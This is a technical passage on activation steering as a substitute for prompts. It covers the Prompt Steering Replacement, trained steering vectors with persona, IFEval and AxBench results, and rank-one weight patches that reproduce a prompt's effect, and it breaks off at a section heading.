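Heyman and Vandeputte call their substitute a Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR. At a given layer, it changes a token's activation as follows:

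$$\mathbf{h}_i \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbf{h}_i + \alpha\,\lambda(\mathbf{h}_i)\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \lambda(\mathbf{h}_i) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

The first step is a probe, a small trained function that reads some property from an activation. It takes the dot product of the activation with a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and adds a number $b$. A ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the token's coefficient, $\lambda$, which scales the steering vector $\mathbf{z}$. The last factor, $\alpha$, is the same for the whole response and lets the user adjust the steering strength.

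For example, let $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$, $b = -1$, $\mathbf{z} = (0, 2)$ and $\alpha = 1$. A token at (3, 1) gets a coefficient of 2 and moves to (3, 5). A token at (0.5, 1) gets a score of −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so it stays where it is. Doubling $\alpha$ moves the first token to (3, 9) but still doesn't move the second. Constant steering would move both tokens the same distance.

The formula builds in Assumption 3.1 by using only one $\mathbf{z}$, and Assumption 3.2a by making the coefficient depend only on the token's own activation. Because $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ are separate vectors, the feature that marks a token for steering can differ from the one that steering adds.

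A single-layer PSR substitutes for the accumulated shift, while an all-layer PSR substitutes for the local shifts. The all-layer PSR has a separate $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and $\mathbf{z}$ for each layer, and each probe's input already includes the effects of steering in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation, an all-layer PSR has $26 \times (2 \times 2{,}304 + 1) = 119{,}834$ trained parameters for each behaviour.

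### Training on successful responses

For each persona trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 training questions with five instructions that encourage the trait and sampled ten responses to each combination, 1,000 in all. They used one automatic judge to score how strongly each response showed the trait and another to score its coherence, then discarded responses that scored below half on either. A PSR trained on the rest imitates the prompt only where the prompt worked, so they note that it might do better than the prompt.

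They compared two training objectives. Let $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and $\hat{p}$ be the activations and next-token probabilities when the model runs with the PSR and without the steering prompt. For a PSR at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the objectives are to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} = \sum_{m=\ell}^{L} \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(m)}(xy'),\ \mathbf{h}^{(m)}(x'y')\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} = -\sum_i \log \hat{p}\,(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i}).$$

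Activation matching, on the left, minimizes the mean squared error (MSE) between the steered activations and those of the prompted run, at the steered layer $\ell$ and every layer above it. Including the later layers discourages a vector that fits well at layer $\ell$ but disrupts the layers after it. An all-layer PSR is trained on all layers at once. Text matching, on the right, makes the prompted response likely and does not directly constrain the activations.

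Activation matching and text matching can lead to different results when the prompt shifts tokens in different directions. Suppose it shifts one token by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2). Shifting both tokens along any single direction leaves at least half of the total squared error. But if the next-token probabilities depend only on the sum of the two entries, adding (1, 1) to both tokens reproduces those probabilities exactly, even though both activations are wrong. Activation matching is therefore the better test of Assumption 3.1, but text matching may be the better way to steer when the assumption fails.

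Training sets $\alpha$ to the judge's score for the trait, so $\lambda$ only has to determine where to steer, not how sycophantic the response is overall. The loss also includes a penalty of $\max(0,\ 1 - \sum_i \lambda(\mathbf{h}_i))$, which is positive when the coefficients add up to less than one. Without it, the ReLU might return zero for every token, and training could no longer adjust the probe.

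### Persona traits

Stronger steering usually brings out more of a trait but makes the text less coherent. To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted $\alpha$ until each method reached the same coherence, either 80 out of 100 or that of the prompted responses. They then scored how strongly the responses to 20 new questions showed the trait. The table gives averages over the three traits, and all its trained methods use activation matching.

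| Method | Llama-3.2-3B at coherence 80 | Llama-3.2-3B at prompt's coherence | Llama-3.1-8B at prompt's coherence | Qwen2.5-7B at prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 79.3 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 91.1 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
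| PSR, all layers | 98.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | – | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the single-layer PSR scores 91.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 46.1 for difference in means. About three-quarters of this gain, 33 points, comes from replacing the difference in means with a trained vector while keeping the coefficient constant. Letting the coefficient vary, as in Assumption 3.2a, adds the other 12. The difference-in-means vector acts only on the response, while the other two methods also act on the question, but this has little effect on the comparison. When restricted to the response, the trained vector scores 78.1 with a constant coefficient and 91.8 with a varying one.

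The 91.1 also isn't comparable with the prompt's 91.5, because the prompted responses were more coherent. At the prompt's level of coherence, the single-layer PSR scores 66.8. It also scores below the prompt in the other two models, so one vector at one layer, even with a coefficient for each token, doesn't replace these prompts.

Steering at every layer does much better. With coherence matched to the prompt's, the all-layer PSR averages 90.9 across the three models, compared with 90.2 for constant vectors and 86.3 for the prompt. The PSR beats constant vectors by five points in one model, trails them by three in another and is about level in the third. Since constant vectors bring out the trait this well, the results suggest that the behaviour doesn't require varying coefficients. However, Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant vectors are easier to overdo, to the point where more steering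 reduces both coherence and the trait.

Adding the same vector at every token can replace a prompt whose effect varies between tokens, because each layer's response to the vector depends on the rest of the activation. The same vector can therefore cause a large change at one token and a small one at another. Heyman and Vandeputte saw signs of this even with a single constant vector, trained by text matching and added at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B. By layer 26, the strength of its effect at each token had started to resemble the prompt's pattern, so the model had apparently recreated some of the unevenness by itself.

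Varying the coefficient can still be useful, especially when a method steers at only one layer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also combined a fixed direction with a coefficient that depends on the context. This method outperformed steering with a fixed coefficient, and it matched or exceeded methods such as LoRA when labelled data were limited.

### Format instructions

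Persona traits can affect a whole response, whereas a format instruction may require particular tokens in particular places. Heyman and Vandeputte tested format instructions using IFEval, a set of instructions that a script can check, such as to write in valid JSON or to use no commas. They used a version from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) that pairs each request with a copy that leaves the instruction out. The steered model receives only the copy, so it has to follow an instruction that isn't in its input. The tests covered 12 types of format instruction and 14 instructions to answer in a given language.

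Stolfo and colleagues had steered with a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$, the difference in means between the two versions at the last token of the input. They also let the coefficient vary from token to token:

$$c = \bar{z} - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ over inputs that contain the instruction. If $\bar{z}$ is 5, tokens whose activations have components of 1, 5 and 7 along $\mathbf{u}$ get coefficients of 4, 0 and −2, and all three end up at 5. The purpose is to avoid steering too much or too little. It also makes the component along $\mathbf{u}$ the same at every token, which is unlike a prompt that acts strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. In their own tests, the method raised accuracy from about 10 percent to about 30 percent. One reason it wasn't higher may be that they applied no steering at all for instructions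 where no layer had helped in validation.

The next table gives the percentage of format instructions followed, with a coherence score for Gemma-2-9B in the last column. "Equalised" is Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of the method from Stolfo and colleagues.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Coherence, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 96.6 |
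| Equalised, one layer | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 | 96.1 |
| Constant, all layers, activation matching | 13.4 | 18.4 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 96.9 |
| Constant, all layers, text matching | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 | 94.4 |
| PSR, one layer, activation matching | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| PSR, one layer, text matching | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 | 95.5 |
| PSR, all layers, activation matching | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 | 95.1 |
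| PSR, all layers, text matching | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 | 82.3 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 | 94.8 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring substitute reaches 71.9 percent, well short of the prompt's 85.7. The all-layer PSR trained by activation matching scores only 0.6 points below that substitute, and its coherence is nearly 13 points higher, so it is arguably the better substitute. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, at least one substitute scores higher than the prompt.

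Constant vectors trained by activation matching were almost as good as the PSR on personas, but they do much worse here. At all layers of Gemma-2-9B, they reach 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for the PSR. A likely reason is that many format instructions require an action at the right moment, such as opening a quotation or starting with a title, and a vector that has the same strength everywhere can't easily do that. The coefficient $\alpha$ was fixed at 1 in these tests, so tuning it might have helped the constant vectors somewhat. On Mistral-7B, however, constant vectors trained by text matching beat every other method, including the prompt. Whether a substitute needs varying coefficients therefore seems to depend on the instruction and, to some extent, on the model.

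The results also bear on Assumption 3.1. Text matching gives the PSR higher accuracy than activation matching in all eight comparisons, often by a wide margin, and for some instructions activation matching barely reduced the error. Together, these results suggest that the prompt's shifts often don't fit one direction, and that a different set of activations can still produce the format.

Some of the failures occur simply because five of the 12 format types include details, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't specify. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, the best substitute's score in Gemma-2-9B rose to 78.7 percent, compared with 85.4 for the prompt. In the other three models, the all-layer PSR with text matching now beat the prompt, for example by 78.8 to 67.6 in Phi-3-mini. So one direction per layer is enough for many fixed formats if the aim is to get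 the format right rather than to reproduce the prompt's activations.

Steering also helps when the instruction is present. Combining the prompt with a single-layer PSR trained by text matching raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 85.7 to 93.1 percent, with almost no loss of coherence. Even a constant vector that reached only 13.4 percent by itself raised accuracy to 91.5 percent when combined with the prompt. Reinforcing an instruction is evidently much easier than replacing it, so a vector that improves a prompted response may still be a very poor substitute for the prompt.

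### Concepts from AxBench

AxBench, a larger benchmark, tests whether a model can work a concept into its answers, for instance by always mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *On representation steering*, steering through activations still lagged behind simple prompting on AxBench as of July 2025. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. Heyman and Vandeputte used 500 concepts for each of two models, with 72 training examples per concept. A stronger model wrote the training responses, so here the shift comes from text that the steered model didn't produce.

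A judge gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a single low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and scores of 0, 2 and 2 give 0. Because small models often leave the concept out, a method can raise its overall score a lot by expressing the concept more often, even if its answers become less relevant.

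| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant, one layer, activation matching | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer, activation matching | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| PSR, one layer, text matching | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Constant, all layers, activation matching | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers, activation matching | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

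The all-layer PSR scores higher than the prompt in both models, 0.871 against 0.731 in the smaller one. Varying the coefficients gives it a modest advantage over constant vectors applied at all layers, but makes no difference at a single layer of the larger model. The better objective for a single-layer PSR is text matching in Gemma-2-2B and activation matching in Gemma-2-9B.

The PSR beats the prompt because it scores higher for expressing the concept, although it scores lower for relevance. In Gemma-2-2B, its average concept score was 1.06, compared with 0.72 for the prompt, and its relevance score was 1.43, compared with 1.76. Both differences were smaller in Gemma-2-9B. An exact copy of the prompt's effect would get the same score as the prompt, so the PSR's higher score shows that it is useful for steering but doesn't do quite what the prompt does.

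In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the PSR independently, along with 22 other methods. They used the same two models but generated their own training data, and measured eleven possible side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. The all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 in Gemma-2-9B. On average, the eleven measures worsened by 11 percent of their range in the 2B model and 12 percent in the 9B model. No activation-steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects.

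Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between concept and relevance on 50 concepts in the smaller model. The PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, while the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. They used a steering factor of 2 for the PSR, which gave the best overall score. If this factor scales the PSR as $\alpha$ does, the vectors were twice as strong as they would need to be to copy the prompt's effect, and some of the lost relevance may come from this extra strength rather than from the learned directions.

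#### Shifts that change direction

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) allowed the direction to vary as well. They trained a small network to compute a shift for each token from its activation, the earlier tokens and a written description of the concept. The network applies the shift in several steps and recalculates it after each one. Like a PSR with text matching, it learns from responses that already express the concept. On 100 concepts, it scored 1.025 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.185 in Gemma-2-9B, higher than the all-layer PSR in both models.

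The shifts the network learned at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294. A method with one direction and positive coefficients would have an average of exactly 1. Tokens close together had more similar shifts. This is some evidence that effective steering benefits from more than one direction, but Jin and colleagues never compared the network's shifts with a prompt's, and training on text alone doesn't require the two to match.

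The network's advantage over the PSR also depends on the training data. The network has 97.6 million parameters in the smaller model, shared among all concepts, and Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it still scored below the prompt on new concepts. When Yang and colleagues trained both methods on the same 500 concepts, the network raised the concept score by 1.06, while the PSR raised it by 1.31. The network also reduced relevance more than the PSR did.

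A trained vector can score well when it is added only to the user's question and not to the response. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) added one to just four tokens of the question and reached 0.905 in Gemma-2-9B, about the same as the best single-layer methods in the table.

### How closely the activations match

Behaviour can't settle whether a substitute reproduces the prompt's shifts, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations too. They ran each method on responses that the prompted model had written and computed the relative error

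$$E = \frac{\|\Delta_{\mathrm{prompt}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{sub}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\mathrm{prompt}}\|},$$

where both shifts are accumulated shifts from the same unsteered run. An exact copy has an error of 0. Doing nothing has an error of 1, since $\Delta_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is then zero. If the prompt's shift is (2, 0), a substitute that adds (1.5, 0) has an error of 0.25. One that adds (2, 2.5) has an error of 1.25, even though it gets the first entry exactly right.

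For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much the shifts differ between the five prompts that ask for the same trait. In Llama-3.2-3B with sycophancy, the all-layer PSR trained by activation matching had the lowest error of any method. From layer 10 upwards, it came clearly closer to the prompt's activations than a reworded prompt did. The other models and traits showed similar trends.

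This is a strong result, but the comparison favors an average. The PSR trains on responses to all five instructions without any label for which instruction produced each response, so it will tend to learn their average effect. Suppose each instruction causes a common shift plus an independent deviation of typical size $\sigma$. The shifts of two instructions then differ by about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 1.41\,\sigma$, while the average of all five differs from each of them by only $\sqrt{0.8}\,\sigma \approx 0.89\,\sigma$. A perfect average would therefore have an error 37 percent lower than an equivalent prompt, without capturing anything specific to the instruction's wording. The result still shows that the PSR captures most of what the five instructions have in common, which is the main thing a substitute for a sycophancy prompt has to do.

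Single-layer methods do much worse at the layer where they act. Their error there exceeds 1, so by this measure the steered activations are further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations are. In later layers, the error falls below 1. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers from an unnatural state and returns to its usual processing. For methods trained by activation matching, some of the improvement must also come from the objective, which includes the later layers. Shifts are larger in those layers in absolute terms, so training may improve the match there at the expense of the steered layer.

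A few tokens that the prompt barely affects can also push the error above 1. Take the earlier example of three tokens with shifts of 4, 0.4 and 2 along one direction, and a constant vector of 2.13. The relative errors are 0.47, 4.33 and 0.07. Their average is 1.62, worse than the 1 that no steering would give, although the vector removes 68 percent of the total squared error. The average is high because constant steering adds the same vector even where the prompt does little, and relative error penalises this heavily.

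Constant vectors added at every layer nevertheless have low errors when trained by activation matching. This fits their good results on personas and the idea that the model can turn equal additions into unequal shifts. But for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, these vectors have low cosine similarity with the PSR's, even at layers where both methods closely match the prompt's activations. The single-layer vectors are almost perpendicular to the all-layer ones at the same layer.

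Different sets of vectors can therefore lead to nearly the same activations. In the all-layer methods, training adjusts each vector to suit the layers above it, so a vector at layer 10 may compensate for something at layer 20 and have little to do with what the prompt does at layer 10. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying a particular layer by replacing the prompt's contribution at that layer and leaving the prompt in place for the others.

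## Folding a prompt into a fixed bias or weight change

Adding the same steering vector to a layer's output at every token is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a fixed vector that some layers add to their output. Constant steering can therefore be built into the model permanently, so it runs without the prompt or any extra step. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that changing a bias and a weight matrix together can exactly replace a piece of any prompt, but each change works for only one token.

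### A rank-one patch for one token

Consider a block with an attention part followed by an MLP, leaving out the residual connections for now. Let $C$ be the full context, $Y$ the piece to remove (here the steering prompt) and $x$ the token that the block is processing. Write $A(C, x)$ for the attention output at that token. The context vector, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, is the difference that $Y$ makes to this output:

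$$\mathbf{a} = A(C \setminus Y,\, x), \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} = A(C, x) - A(C \setminus Y,\, x).$$

It equals the $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ derived from the softmax split as a sum over heads, provided the remaining tokens enter the layer with the same activations in both cases.

The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. With the prompt this gives $W(\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$, and without it $W\mathbf{a}$. To get the first result from the second input, we need a matrix $M$ such that $(W + M)\,\mathbf{a} = W(\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$, which simplifies to $M\mathbf{a} = W\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

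$$M = \frac{(W\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{a}$ confirms it, since $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{a} = \|\mathbf{a}\|^2$. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input it would have received with the prompt, so the block's output is the same. This requires only that $\mathbf{a}$ isn't zero, because every matrix sends the zero vector to zero.

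$M$ has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of $W\boldsymbol{\delta}$. For any other input $\mathbf{u}$, it adds $W\boldsymbol{\delta}$ times the coefficient $(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{u})/\|\mathbf{a}\|^2$. A rank-one patch is thus a steering vector with a coefficient computed from the activation, much like a PSR without the cut at zero.

Suppose $W$ is the identity, $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (0, 0.5)$. The table compares the patch for this token with a fixed vector of (0, 0.5).

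| Input | With the patch | With the fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |

The patch and the fixed vector both reproduce the prompt's effect on the first token. The patch does nothing to (0, 1), because that input is perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}$, whereas the fixed vector shifts all four inputs equally. The other three tokens' context vectors, which the derivation didn't use, determine whether the patch or the fixed vector is closer to the prompt's effect on those tokens.

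The patch leaves (0, 1) unchanged only because we chose the smallest matrix that works. Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one solution has the form $(W\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}/(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a})$ for some vector $\mathbf{w}$. With $\mathbf{w} = (1, 1)$, the patch is still exact for the first token but moves (0, 1) to (0, 1.5), just as the fixed vector does.

Each token has its own $\mathbf{a}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so each needs its own patch, including each new token of the response. The model never computes these patches. Its weights stay fixed, and it attends to the prompt as usual. This is why Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit. The patched model would have given the same output through a different computation. To find a patch, a researcher must first run the model with the prompt, as with Δ.

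### Why residual connections need a vector as well

In a real transformer, the attention output reaches the end of the block by two paths, one through the MLP and one around it. Leaving out normalisation, the block computes

$$T(C, x) = A(C, x) + W'\,g\big(W A(C, x) + \mathbf{b}\big) + \mathbf{b}',$$

where $A$ now includes the token's own residual stream, $g$ is the MLP's nonlinear function, $W'$ is its output matrix, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}'$ are biases. Patching $W$ corrects the path through the MLP. The path around it still carries $\mathbf{a}$ instead of $\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, so the output falls short by exactly $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. In the example, the prompted block outputs (1, 0.5) plus the MLP's result, while the block with only $W$ patched outputs (1, 0) plus the same result. Adding (0, 0.5) to $\mathbf{b}'$ closes the gap.

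The bias change supplies the part of the local shift that attention adds directly, and the matrix change supplies the rest by making the MLP respond as if it had received that addition. Dherin and colleagues compare the bias change to a steering vector and the matrix change to the rank-one edits that other researchers use to alter facts stored in a model.

Their Theorem C.2 extends the result to a stack of blocks. If the patches in the first block reproduce its prompted output, the second block receives the same input as in the prompted run, so the same construction works there and in each later block. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and prompted outputs of the blocks agreed to about one part in a million.

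#### Other architectures

Two later papers extended the theorem to more realistic networks. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) pointed out that the original version for residual connections didn't match the standard block, because it left the token's own residual stream out of the MLP's input. They proved a corrected version for every token position and every block, including blocks that normalise the vector before attention and before the MLP. Their experiments, like the original ones, used small transformers trained on linear regression.

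*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers models such as Llama and Gemma, which have no output bias to change. In a Llama-style block, a second rank-one patch to the MLP's output matrix can add $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ instead. Gemma rescales the MLP's output after that matrix, multiplying each entry by a learned number, so Goldwaser and colleagues change those numbers. Each number changes by the corresponding entry of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ divided by the value that the number multiplies. If the entry of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is 0.5 and that value is 0.001, the number has to change by 500, and if the value is zero, no change works.

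They tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B with prompts such as one asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. For every new token, they recomputed the patches to absorb the prompt and the response so far. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted one every time. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, it did so 87.5 percent of the time. A version of the patch that avoids most of the division restored full agreement in the 16-bit format.

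### How much the equivalence establishes

A fair objection is that such a result is nearly true by construction. A matrix can send any nonzero vector to any other, so a patch that only has to work for one input must exist. In Innocenti and Achour's general formula, the patch is $W(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{f}^{\top}/\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$, where $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the MLP's inputs without and with the context. This formula would also work if $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ came from two unrelated texts.

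Dherin and colleagues accept much of this. They note that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, even in an untrained network, and that a different kind of layer could replace attention. They describe the context vector as an analytical device, like the interventions researchers use to test causes. It measures what would change if the piece of context were absent, and the model doesn't compute it in a single run.

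Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many weight changes give the same output. In theory, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context, although this caused numerical problems in their tests. They also say that rewriting context as a weight change doesn't prove that the transformer carries out a corresponding learning algorithm. They prove that the equivalence can fail if a block normalises the MLP's output without an adjustable scale, because the length of that output then has a fixed limit and attention can require a larger change than the MLP can make. They know of no model in use with this design.

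#### The gradient-descent reading

Dherin and colleagues also relate the patches to learning. As a prompt grows one token at a time, the patch for a given query changes, giving a sequence of weights $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ They show that each step has the form of gradient descent, the usual training method, which moves the weights in the direction that most reduces a loss. But they point out that any sequence of additions has this form. If a step adds a matrix $G$, a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G^{\top}W)/h$ would also add $G$. In their account, the important part is the content of $G$, which is the effect of one more token on the attention output.

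Two further arguments suggest that these implicit weight updates resemble real learning. With linear attention and hand-picked weights, the whole sequence of updates equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples in the prompt. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the test error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. The first argument shows that a transformer could learn this way. The second is better evidence, but it concerns a network whose only task is to infer a rule from numerical examples. Neither implies that a chat model undergoes anything like training when someone asks it to be agreeable.

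### From token patches to a reusable one

The theorem is more useful in practice if one patch can serve many tokens, but such a patch isn't guaranteed to work, because the same matrix and vector have to fit many different pairs of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed update can't be exact in general. The patch varies from token to token even with linear attention, where the prompt contributes a fixed matrix times the query, because the patch multiplies the attention output and not the query.

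They therefore looked for the best approximation by fitting one matrix to between 1 and 100 queries for the same context, in a one-layer transformer trained on regression. With few queries, the matrix did better on those queries than on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed this into a method for language models that replaces the bias changes with a thought vector and the rank-one patches with a thought matrix.

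The thought vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the one that minimises the total squared distance to the context vectors $\boldsymbol{\delta}_1, \dots, \boldsymbol{\delta}_n$ of $n$ tokens. Setting the derivative of that total to zero gives

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{b} - \boldsymbol{\delta}_i) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \boldsymbol{\delta}_i.$$

Mazzawi and colleagues present this as the justification for steering with averaged differences, and it does support using the difference in means: if every token must receive the same vector, the mean is the closest fit. This reasoning depends on averaging the right differences. Here they come from the same text with and without the instruction, whereas most recipes for steering vectors compare different texts. The vector that best fits the activations also may not be the best at producing a behaviour. In Heyman and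 Vandeputte's tests, a trained constant vector did far better than a difference in means.

The thought matrix comes from a regression. It minimises the total error in the equation that each token's patch solves exactly:

$$M = \arg\min_{M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|M\mathbf{a}_i - W\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|^2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{a}_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

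Take three tokens with $\mathbf{a}$ equal to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let $W$ again be the identity. The prompt shifts the first by (0, 0.5) and leaves the other two alone. One matrix can fit the first two tokens perfectly, but it would then shift the third by (0, 0.5) as well. The regression compromises with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & -1/6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which misses each token's shift by 1/6. The total squared error is 0.083, compared with 0.167 for the mean vector and 0.25 for doing nothing.

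A matrix must also give opposite inputs opposite corrections, a limitation that a constant vector doesn't have. If tokens with activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both need a shift of (0, 0.5), a constant vector would correct both exactly, but the best matrix is zero. This may matter less in practice if the activations share a large common component, because a matrix can map that component to a roughly constant shift.

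### The algorithm, layer by layer

Mazzawi and colleagues start with an instruction and a few examples of inputs with answers. The answer text is the same with and without the instruction, as in the definition of Δ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model with the instruction and record the attention output at every layer and token.
2. Starting at the lowest layer, run the model without the instruction, using all the patches made so far, and record the attention output there.
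3. Subtract the second set of outputs from the first to get a discrepancy for each token.
4. Average the discrepancies to get the thought vector, and solve the regression to get the thought matrix.
5. Add both to that layer's weights, multiplied by a step size, and move up to the next layer.

Because step 2 uses the patched model, each layer corrects only what the layers below have not corrected. The procedure can run several times with a small step size. The regression can also penalize large matrix entries (ridge regression) to keep the matrix from overfitting the examples.

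Mazzawi and colleagues adapt the method for Gemma, whose MLP has two input matrices and no bias. They run a separate regression for each input matrix. Since there is no bias to hold the thought vector, they fit a change to the MLP's output matrix that adds approximately the right amount. That amount depends on the token, so the patched Gemma contains no truly constant vector. They report results only for the complete patch, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributes.

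### Results on Gemma 3 1B

The next table compares Gemma 3 1B, given the instruction, with the patched model, given only the input. Mazzawi and colleagues used ten examples to compute each patch for arithmetic and translation, and five for capitals.

| Task | Original, with instruction (%) | Patched, without instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Add three digits | 100 | 100 |
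| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic patches perform as well as the instruction, but the test is easy. Every problem uses three single digits, so the patch has already been fitted to most of the tokens in the test, and the scores are the best of ten steps on a test set of 20 problems. For translation, another language model judged similarity in meaning, so a wrong but related word gets partial credit. Answers on the capitals task had to match exactly, and the patch lost two-fifths of the accuracy on that task.

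The patch also lowered the toxicity rate when rewriting toxic sentences, from 90.5 to 6.2 percent, about the same as the instruction (6.7 percent). Its rewrites were somewhat less similar to the reference answers, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1 for the instruction.

In the hardest test, the prompt was a made-up dictionary of keys and values. Mazzawi and colleagues computed the patch from queries worded in three ways, such as "the value of M["key"] is", then tested it on those wordings and three new ones, such as a request to retrieve the entry's content.

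| Entries | Dictionary in the prompt (%) | Patched, same wordings (%) | Patched, new wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 100 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 91 | 42.7 |

The scores in the second column are for the original wordings. There is no score for the new wordings with the dictionary in the prompt, so some of the drop could come from harder questions, though a model that can read the dictionary would probably answer most of them.

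### What a single patch loses

A dictionary is a bad case for averaging because the prompt has to do something different for each key. Attention finds the entry that matches the query and copies its value. The average of 32 such effects is a mixture of 32 values, which is useless for any one key, so the correct value has to come mostly from the matrix, which must map each query's activation to the right shift. The matrix has enough capacity for this, since it can fit as many tokens as an activation has entries if their activations are independent. But it is fitted only to the activations in the regression. A new wording produces different activations, and the shifts the matrix gives them may be wrong. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the structure of the prompts.

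The small number of examples makes this worse. The regression has a unique solution only if the tokens' activations span the whole space, which has more than a thousand dimensions in Gemma 3 1B. Five or ten short examples can't supply that many independent activations. Mazzawi and colleagues also left out the ridge penalty in the tests on arithmetic, translation, toxicity and capitals.

#### Averaging over the wrong tokens

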